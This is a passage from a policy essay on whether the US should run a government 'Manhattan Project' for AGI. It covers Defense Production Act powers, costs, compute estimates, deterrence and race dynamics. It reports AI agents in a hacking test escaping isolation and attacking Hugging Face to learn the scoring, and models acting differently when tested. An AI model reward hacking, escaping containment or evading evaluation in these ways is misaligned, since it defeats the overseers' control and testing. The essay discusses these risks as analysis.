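The government can also buy part of a company, which gives the firm cash without a loan and may give officials some influence over it. A Senate defence committee wanted to restrain the practice, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). Its proposals in the annual defence policy bill included limits on direct investments, an oversight board and compulsory briefings. Congress had still not passed the bill in early December.

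### Land, power and clearances

The government owns a great deal of land, including military bases and nuclear research sites, and agencies can lease some of it for data centres. Developers on federal sites can avoid many local planning rules, and the sites may already have guards, fences and a strong grid connection. The Energy Department chose four such sites for AI data centres in July 2025. Developers still need environmental reviews, though Congress or the agencies can shorten them, and electricity from a grid they share with other customers.

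Washington has less power over that part. State officials have opposed the gas pipeline to New York for years, and a federal grant doesn't give its builders the state's consent. In an electricity shortage, the energy secretary can order power plants to keep running for up to 90 days at a time, but can't use that authority to build new ones. The Senate has passed a bill to speed up approvals for energy and building projects, but the House had not passed it by 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

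Security clearances would also slow a mobilisation. The government investigates people, often for months, before they can work with classified information, and their employer needs clearance for both the company and the building. Foreign citizens are generally not eligible, though in rare cases they can get limited access to information at lower classification levels. An AI company with many foreign researchers would have to exclude them from the classified work, move them to other projects, or wait for Congress to change the rules.

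The government also can't classify a private company's research just because the research is powerful. Under the executive order on classified information, officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced, paid for or otherwise controls it. The main exception is Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, which has its own law. Without a similar law for AI, the government would usually bring a company's work under secrecy rules through a contract, which the company would have to sign.

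### What these powers do not allow

Ball was right that a DX rating does not permit the government to seize private assets, and Title III doesn't either. These powers also don't allow officials to merge OpenAI with Google, take a company's trained model without its agreement, or forbid a company from building AGI on its own. The priority power expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to make a researcher work on the programme.

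The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The year before, President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Court's main objection was that Congress hadn't given him the power, so a future Congress could authorise a president to seize an AI company, with compensation for its owners.

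An older law, the Selective Service Act, lets the president take possession of a company's plant and run it if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that the armed forces need. The priorities system rests partly on this law. A president might try to use the Act to seize a data centre, but it is unclear whether a court would agree that training a model counts as producing "articles or materials". Even if the court did agree, the president would gain the building and its computers but no right to the services of the staff who know how to use them.

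### The Act's record with AI, and its expiry date

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's power to gather information about industry. It required companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Commerce proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required regular reports, but hadn't completed it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order shows that a government can use the Act to learn what companies are building without taking over the work. Critics thought the order stretched a law meant for supplying armies.

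In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to go much further and use the Act to force Anthropic to remove limits on the armed forces' use of its Claude models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company refused to remove the limits, and Trump told agencies to stop using its products instead. The courts therefore never had to decide whether the Act allows such an order.

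The government would have had a good argument if it had wanted the version of Claude that Anthropic sells, but it wanted different terms and perhaps a differently trained model. Under the regulation, a supplier can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply and insist on its usual terms of sale. The Act is broader, and allows the president to require anyone he finds capable of filling an order to accept it. A court would have to decide whether Claude without its restrictions is the same product Anthropic already sells. If it is a new product, the government would in effect be ordering a company to invent something, and the Act has rarely been used that way.

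All of this depends on Congress renewing the Act. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but section 2004 of the stopgap law, as printed in the Congressional Record, moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). On 3 December The Rio Times reported that Congress had still not extended the stopgap. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* had said another short-term law seemed inevitable, and the White House had suggested one running to 31 March. A new stopgap wouldn't automatically extend the Act, because last time Congress had to add a separate clause to do so.

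If the Defense Production Act lapsed, most of Titles I and III would expire. Contracts already signed under it would remain valid, and the armed forces could still claim priority for some orders under the Selective Service Act. A ten-year programme based on the Defense Production Act would depend on Congress continuing to renew it, and Congress has lately been renewing it for ten weeks at a time.

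### From large customer to state laboratory

These tools could support several different programmes. In the mildest, the government is a large customer that buys models and computing time, uses ratings when supplies are short, and leaves the companies to own and run everything. This needs money and perhaps easier multiyear contracts, but hardly any other new law. It best fits the text of the Commission's recommendation, which mentions contracts for leading companies but not a public laboratory.

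A coordinated consortium would ask the companies to work together. Competitors that share plans or divide up work usually risk breaking antitrust law, but the Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements that protect them. Trump invoked this part of the Act for munitions in June 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the move took nine months to prepare and would let arms makers collaborate in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's industrial policy chief, said he wanted the companies' "collective wisdom" on supply problems, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

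AI companies could use such an agreement to share security warnings, agree on safety tests or allocate scarce chips. But unlike munitions makers, AI companies don't depend on the Pentagon for most of their sales, so OpenAI or Google could stay out of a consortium, or join and withhold its best ideas. Nine months is also a long time when the lead in AI may be only a few months.

Under close supervision, the companies would stay private, but officials would watch them and set conditions. A contract could require vetted staff, guarded buildings, regular inspections and government approval before a large training run. Owning shares in the company might give the government some additional influence, and it could use the Act's information power to require regular reports, as it did in 2023. Most of these conditions bind only a company that accepts them in exchange for government money or secrets.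 To supervise a company that wants neither, the government would need a licensing law like the one Harris and colleagues proposed.

A state laboratory would need the most from Congress. The government has long owned laboratories that contractors run, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. It could build a new one on federal land, equip it using DX orders, and give its staff security clearances. It could also use patented inventions without permission, because the law limits the patent owner to suing for compensation. But the best AI methods are mostly trade secrets, and the people who know them already have well-paid jobs. The government would have to persuade them to join the laboratory, or hire one of the AI companies to run it.

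## Is the Manhattan Project a sound model in size and organisation?

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, and the Apollo moon programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973. Some policymakers wanted a similar effort for energy, so in 2009 Deborah Stine compared the two for Congress in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Her comparison also covered government-funded energy research since the 1973 oil crisis.

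| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Federal energy research, 1974–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Rough cost in 2026 dollars | $33 billion | $150 billion | $180 billion |
| Length | 5 years | 14 years | 35 years |
| Share of federal spending in peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of GDP in peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The 2026 figures assume that American prices have risen by about half since 2008.

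### What the same effort would cost now

The American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, so the share of GDP is a better measure of effort than the price-adjusted cost. US GDP was running at $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*, a series in a Federal Reserve database. The peak share of either programme would therefore come to

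$$0.004 \times \$31.1\text{ trillion} \approx \$124\text{ billion a year}$$

The economy has grown since then. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 6.2%, before adjusting for inflation. A full year at that rate would raise the sum to about $132 billion.

Private companies already spend much more than a Manhattan-sized budget. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for investment in 2026. The total was $720–740 billion, between five and six times that budget and up from the $650 billion that Chan counted in the spring. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or about the cost of the whole Manhattan Project at today's prices every two weeks.

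The companies' total includes some spending outside AI and outside the United States, since Amazon's figure covers warehouses and the companies also build data centres abroad. James Hamilton writes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that much of the AI investment goes on imported goods, so its net contribution to GDP is smaller. But even half of the total would be nearly three times $132 billion.

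If Congress did provide $132 billion a year and the companies didn't cut their own spending in response, total investment would rise by about 18%. The four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and at that pace they would add 18% by themselves in a little over three months. If their growth slowed to 20% a year, it would take them about 11 months. The case for a state programme therefore has to rest mainly on something other than the money it would provide.

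Public money would matter more if private investors pulled back, and there are some signs of strain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is what a company has left after running costs and investments, so these three now have to draw on savings or raise money from investors. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. If investors stopped funding them, a government could step in with loans and purchase commitments, but it would be rescuing an existing industry, whereas the Manhattan Project had to create one in 1942.

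### Epoch AI's estimate

A government could also gather the computing power that companies already own. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what this might achieve. They published the estimate with Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. They imagined the US government starting a project that consolidates private computing power and whose spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They assumed plentiful money and political support, and asked what would be possible within physical limits. They weren't recommending or predicting such a project.

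The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Berg and Ho started from $244 billion a year for three years and a run lasting 100 days:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

The 0.8 is the share of the money that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. The next three numbers are the annual budget, the operations per second that a dollar buys, and the seconds in 100 days. The 0.4 is included because the chips run at only 40% of their theoretical maximum, and the final 2 reflects a switch to less precise numbers that chips can process twice as fast.

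For a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's American sales forward and arrived at a stock equivalent to about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. Running all of these for 100 days would give about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations. They settled on $2 \times 10^{29}$ by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the number used to train GPT-4 and 2,000 times the threshold in Biden's reporting order.

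The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, twice Stine's figure for Apollo, because Berg and Ho counted everything NASA spent. (By Stine's figures, Apollo took two-thirds of NASA's spending in its peak year, so all of NASA would come to about 0.6%.) Using the Manhattan Project's 0.4% halves the result of the first calculation, to about $6 \times 10^{28}$. A factor of two is small compared with a 10,000-fold increase, so this does not weaken the estimate much.

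More importantly, the two routes give similar answers. The private sector was already on course to buy roughly the hardware that an Apollo-sized budget would pay for, so the project would mostly bring that hardware under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, a gain of roughly one year at the growth rate of the time, which was about fourfold a year. They estimated that the whole project would gain about two years.

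Both gains are in computing power, and nobody knows how much of it AGI requires. Berg and Ho also warned that developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before they risk an enormous training run, and a government can't speed up these experiments much by spending more. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model released in February 2025, took longer and more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

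Their date has also slipped, because the first calculation assumes three years of purchases from 2025, and a government that started in 2027 would finish around 2030. An earlier Epoch report had examined whether the industry could reach about the same size by then without a national project. A government that started late would still gain from consolidation, since it would take over all the chips that companies had bought in the meantime.

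### Chips, memory and electricity

Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run a government project could only take chips from other customers. Berg and Ho acknowledged that the extra demand could raise prices substantially, but left this out of the estimate. They also noted that the government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which would also make Nvidia's chips harder to get.

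They modelled electricity and set other bottlenecks aside, including memory. An AI processor needs large amounts of very fast memory to keep it supplied with data, and almost all of it comes from three companies, two of them South Korean. A DX rating can't compel factories in South Korea or Taiwan.

Companies with plenty of money are already running into delays. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

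Power supply is harder to speed up than data centre construction. xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, when even 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. Power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have taken around five years to build. Berg and Ho calculated that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts if all the chips were in one place, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They still thought it feasible, because developers planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of additional gas-fired capacity in 2027. New gas plants might cost about $8 billion, a small part of the project's total cost, so the government could afford to pay extra for speed.

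The power estimate looks optimistic. Berg and Ho assume that the chips run at 40% utilisation, and from their figures they appear to have scaled the electricity to 40% of the maximum as well. But a chip that performs 40% of its theoretical maximum number of operations uses much more than 40% of its maximum power. The true requirement could be about twice their estimate, in which case the 8.8 gigawatts wouldn't be enough. They also proposed requisitioning power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows that. Officials could place priority orders for electricity instead. Splitting the training run between several sites would also help. Berg and Ho analysed a single site because it is the hardest case.

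China might find it easier to concentrate its computing power. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months, perhaps beside the Three Gorges Dam, and gather its chips there. Ball concluded that the United States wouldn't obviously win a race between two command economies. Patel was speaking in 2024, when Nvidia was shipping China large numbers of a less powerful chip. Since then, China has been short of chips.

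### A clear goal and one customer

Stine thought the clarity of the goal was one of the main differences between the Manhattan Project and energy research. The army had to produce a bomb, and the explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 proved that it had. Apollo also had a clear goal, which was to put people on the moon and bring them back. The energy programme was meant to make energy clean, cheap and secure, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Over its 35 years it cost more than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and it has a much poorer reputation.

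AGI shares the energy programme's weakness, because there is no agreed test for it. A programme could have a narrower goal, such as building an AI system that can do the work of a good AI researcher. But its sponsors would then have to explain why the country urgently needed that particular system.

The customers differ too. The government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the moon landing, whereas energy technology had to attract other buyers. One failed energy programme was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to support large projects that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen, though it also had administrative and environmental problems and little support from President Reagan. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, and an expensive government system could similarly be overtaken by something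 cheaper. A secret AGI built only for the armed forces would avoid this problem.

Energy research is an imperfect comparison because it never received more than 0.1% of GDP in a year and might have done better with four times as much. Still, AGI is not in the same class as the atomic bomb by Stine's criteria.

### How much the scientists knew

Fabius Maximus' blog post about Stine's comparison, *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (2010), argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were engineering projects based on science that was already well developed. There is a good deal of truth in this. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and by 1941 physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need.

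But it understates how risky the project was. Nobody had produced a controlled chain reaction when Roosevelt gave his tentative approval in January 1942. The army didn't know which bomb material it could make in quantity, so it built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium reactors in Washington State at the same time. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium wouldn't work in the simple design they had planned, and had to reorganise the laboratory around a much harder one. An early estimate put the cost at $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost, which also covered two more years, was about 15 times that.

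AI researchers have even less to go on. Their closest equivalent to the physicists' calculations is a set of "scaling laws", which predict how a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text will shrink as developers add data and computing power. Ball pointed out that each further improvement takes exponentially more resources, and he doubted that better guesses alone would lead to flashes of genius. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint people. Todd's comparison of forecasts with later progress suggests that such scepticism has mostly been wrong, but past successes don't show how much more computing power AGI would take.

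Ball's question about what to build has held up better. He wondered whether the Defense Department would choose the right mix of data centres. OpenAI had just introduced models that spend more computing power on each answer, and he noted that this work suits data centres near cities, while training can happen almost anywhere. A government that committed to one huge training site in 2024 might now want something else.

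### Secrecy and foreign scientists

Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls "essentially a 'blank check'", without knowing what it was for. An opinion article in Common Dreams opposing a second such project says that wartime secrecy also suppressed the objections of some of the scientists.

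A modern government couldn't hide a project that uses more electricity than New York City, though it could try to hide the methods. It would also be starting late, because companies in several countries already sell advanced models or give them away. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, wrote that for governments hoping to monopolise AI, "the cat is out of the bag". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the release of a powerful AI model to the public. Ball asked whether the military would release AGI or keep it for the government and a few partners, and the Commission didn't say.

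Secrecy also failed to protect the plutonium bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed it to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949.

The Manhattan Project would have been much weaker without foreigners, although anyone who wants to keep them out of an AGI project can cite Fuchs. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Manhattan Project* (2017) describes it as an Anglo-American effort, and many of its leading scientists were refugees from Europe. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that achieved the first chain reaction, was at the time a citizen of Italy, which was at war with the United States. Today's clearance rules would probably exclude him.

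Experts were also easier to recruit in 1942. No American company was building atomic bombs, and most nuclear physicists worked at universities that couldn't afford a uranium plant, so the government could offer them equipment they could get nowhere else. The best AI researchers today already have enormous data centres to work with, and the government would first have to break up existing AI labs to reproduce the 1942 arrangement.

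### Ball's alternative analogy

Ball thought electricity and computers might be better comparisons than the bomb. No modern army can fight without them, because they run the factories that make its weapons, the supply lines that deliver them and the systems inside them. Yet nobody thinks of an army's most fearsome weapons as "electrical". A "Manhattan Project for electricity" sounds odd because there is no single object to build. Ball also doubted that the military uses described in the Commission's report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, would come from large general-purpose models.

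He held this view tentatively, calling the answers "far from obvious" and accepting that an AGI effort might need data centres costing $100 billion or more, which would resemble the Manhattan Project. The computer also supports his view less than he suggests. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate the paths of shells, and in the 1950s the Air Force spent billions of dollars on a computerised air-defence network. Governments can do a lot to speed up a general-purpose technology, though these projects built machines for specific military jobs.

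*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, an online essay, makes a similar comparison with electricity, aerospace and the internet. One reader replied that none of those has a difficult step that a government can watch and control. Nuclear weapons have one, because enriching uranium takes a large, conspicuous plant. Advanced AI has one too if it needs an enormous cluster of chips. The reply is good, but it mainly supports controlling chips. Governments have spent decades restricting enrichment in countries where they did not want to build a bomb themselves.

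### The case for spreading AI instead

If AI is like electricity, a country gains most by using it widely. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century but gained little at first, because owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. An army that buys an excellent AI system may be in a similar position, because it still has to make its data usable, retrain its staff and choose which decisions to hand over.

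NSCAI gave similar advice in 2021, and Mitre's reading of military history supports it. Public money would also achieve more here than in building the best model. Companies already compete fiercely to do that, so another $132 billion might speed that up by only a few months, whereas only the government will reform the Pentagon's purchasing or train its clerks. The same $132 billion is more than four times the annual research budget that NSCAI wanted, and nearly all of it would pay for things the market neglects.

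Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion article, would go further and move computing power away from AI research. It calls for each leading developer to devote at least 75% of its computing power to businesses, researchers and the public, and cites an estimate, without naming the source, that developers now use less than 40% to run their systems for any practical purpose. The article overstates its case by treating nearly all the rest as a race to build AI that improves itself, since developers also need computing power to train the products people use. But there is a real choice between training and other uses. In Berg and Ho's project, every chip in the pool would spend 100 days on one training run, so hospitals, companies and the armed forces would have to do without those chips, and the cloud companies would lose income when most of them are already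 short of cash.

Diffusion would be a poor policy if the first country to have AGI gained a sudden and permanent lead, because a well-trained army with last year's models might then be helpless. A government that can't tell whether this will happen could still pay for diffusion, which is useful in either case, and leave the companies to pay for developing frontier models.

### What only a state can supply

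Defenders of a national project can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the government is needed for reasons other than money. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the army made the scientists' breakthroughs possible by building and guarding the secret towns, moving supplies and running counterintelligence. Groves could also use a top priority rating, AAA, to get materials ahead of other wartime programmes. Even rich companies can't do most of this for themselves.

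Counterintelligence, which Aschenbrenner also stressed, is the best example, despite Fuchs. Permits are another. Berg and Ho's figures suggest that power plants will hold up a large project for longer than anything else a government can influence. But neither job requires the government to build AGI, or even to choose who should. The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* already promises faster permits for private data centres. (It also features the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science that Trump's order called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to CAFE.)

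Coordination is the only benefit that seems to need a national project. Competing companies won't lend one another their chips, and consolidation accounts for about half of the two years in Berg and Ho's estimate. The gain shrinks if the project divides its resources between methods, as the army did when it pursued uranium and plutonium together. If officials gathered all the computing power and divided it equally among three teams with different methods, each team would have only about one and a half times as much as the largest single project had before. Ordinary growth would bring that increase in three or four months. To keep the full year, officials would have to give all the computing power to one method.

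## Would a government race to AGI make a country safer?

A government that put all the country's computing power behind one method might reach AGI about a year sooner. Several writers argue that racing to get there would make the country less safe, because a race could start a war, or produce a system nobody can control, before anyone had won. They mostly write about superintelligence, because that is the kind of AI that might give its owner a decisive advantage.

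### Taking the racers at their word

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for a race depends on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. The paper doesn't defend either belief, but argues that anyone who holds both should be afraid of racing.

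They argue that a race could lead to war. A decisive advantage over China has to include a way round China's nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders understand that, they will see an American project close to success as the end of their ability to defend themselves. They might attack its data centres or chip factories while they still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope to keep the war small.

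Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without running a large risk of this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide the project, but China could watch its electricity use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

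If China can steal the project's results by spying, the United States gains little by building AGI first. If China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack. Guarding everything in one place also gives an attacker a single target.

This argument is strong against someone who is certain about superintelligence, but weaker against someone who wants a programme as insurance. A government that sees a one-in-four chance of superintelligence proving decisive might spend a fortune on it, yet be unwilling to attack a nuclear power. So there is a fourth possibility, in which China believes in superintelligence enough to compete but not enough to fight.

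Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but share some of this doubt. They expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a visible "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, could change minds quickly. A government might also act on unfounded fear. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, but a government that doubted this might still be quick to use force in a crisis over Taiwan.

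The danger of war is therefore probably small when a programme begins and greatest near the end, when its sponsors will be least willing to stop.

### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, the danger of losing control of it is greater, for two reasons. First, a system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it stopped obeying them. Second, the advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too fast for other countries to keep up. Its makers would then have little time to check whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked, and the race would tempt them to move people and money out of that work. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely a loss of control is.

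The point about severity is true almost by definition. The point about likelihood establishes only that a race raises the risk, not that the risk is high. Researchers disagree widely about how high the risk would be without a race. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

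Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the score developers use to train them. In one of their examples, from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the agents attacked the site mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

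These agents were doing a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be from an accounting program, and nobody has reported a catastrophe. But OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced AI companies, and it failed to contain systems far short of superintelligence. Such behaviour has also become harder to find in advance, because advanced models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. An official who thinks a crash programme is unlikely to lose control of its systems has to explain why it would contain them better than OpenAI did while working faster.

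Finally, Katzke and Futerman object that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could use it against their own country's institutions, so an American victory might not save American democracy. How serious that danger is depends on who would run the project.

### Would a rational country hold back?

Defenders of racing can accept all these dangers and still argue that a country has no choice, because if the other side will race anyway, holding back means losing. People who argue this usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

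Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to race only if it expects its rival to. They illustrate it with the following payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from holding back | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth only 2 because the winner still faces the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

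$$10p > 2p + (1 - p)$$

which means when $p$ is above one in nine. A country wouldn't need much trust to hold back on these terms, and this is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman disagree with their opponents about how good it would be to win a race that the other side had stayed out of, not about game theory. How good it would be depends mostly on how likely the winner is to keep control.

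Katzke and Futerman also explain why a country might race despite a serious risk of disaster. Suppose American leaders think that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. If they don't build one, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it, because 10% is the smaller risk. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if an agreement cut the 20% to 5%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

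### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that rivals would let any country win a race to AGI. Two months earlier, Schmidt's own organisation had called for AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarise the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance, and would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first.

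Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted to turn that impulse into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could start by covertly sabotaging the rival's training runs, and could go as far as physically damaging its data centres. If both sides knew this, neither would make such a bid.

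They proposed several measures to keep the threats from escalating. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to different provocations. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack needn't kill many people. They would also let each other see some of what happens inside, so that nobody attacked by mistake, and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other groups that threats can't deter.

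MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate, which it can do after it has been attacked. A state that relies on MAIM has to find a rival's project, recognise that it is about to become dangerous and damage it enough to stop it, all before the project is finished.

Critics doubt each of these steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, would not reveal a better training method.

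The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks MAIM is unlikely to be an effective or stable deterrent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR couldn't estimate very precisely how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, then decide whether to attack on that basis.

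MIRI also thinks deterrence would be volatile because the stakes are immense and so much is uncertain, and it questions whether sabotage could stop a rival from reaching its goal. Wildeford's title is blunter: *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The best-known precedent suggests that sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

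Hendrycks and Khoja still thought deterrence was the best option when they returned to the debate in September 2025. They have a good reply to critics who argue that MAIM would be unstable, which is that the world might be no more stable without it. If governments would be tempted to sabotage one another's projects anyway, agreed warnings and remote data centres are better than improvising in a crisis.

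Their criticisms also slightly strengthen the case for racing. If sabotage wouldn't work, the United States has less reason to fear that China would stop its programme. It would still have to fear an attempt, because an attack can start a war even if it fails to stop the programme.

A government programme would be more exposed to attack than the companies. Rendall and colleagues doubted that a state would go to war over activity that looks harmless. A secret national programme named after the project that built the atomic bomb would look more threatening than commercial data centres used to write emails and computer code. The single huge site that Berg and Ho analysed would also be much easier to find and hit than data centres scattered across several states and companies.

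### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which precautions slow teams down. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

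The teams also have a level of enmity, $e$. If $e$ is 0, they don't mind who succeeds. If $e$ is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams will go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

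$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least as large as $en$, skill matters so much more than haste that every team chooses complete safety.

With $\mu$ set at 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
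| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a disaster also becomes more likely when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

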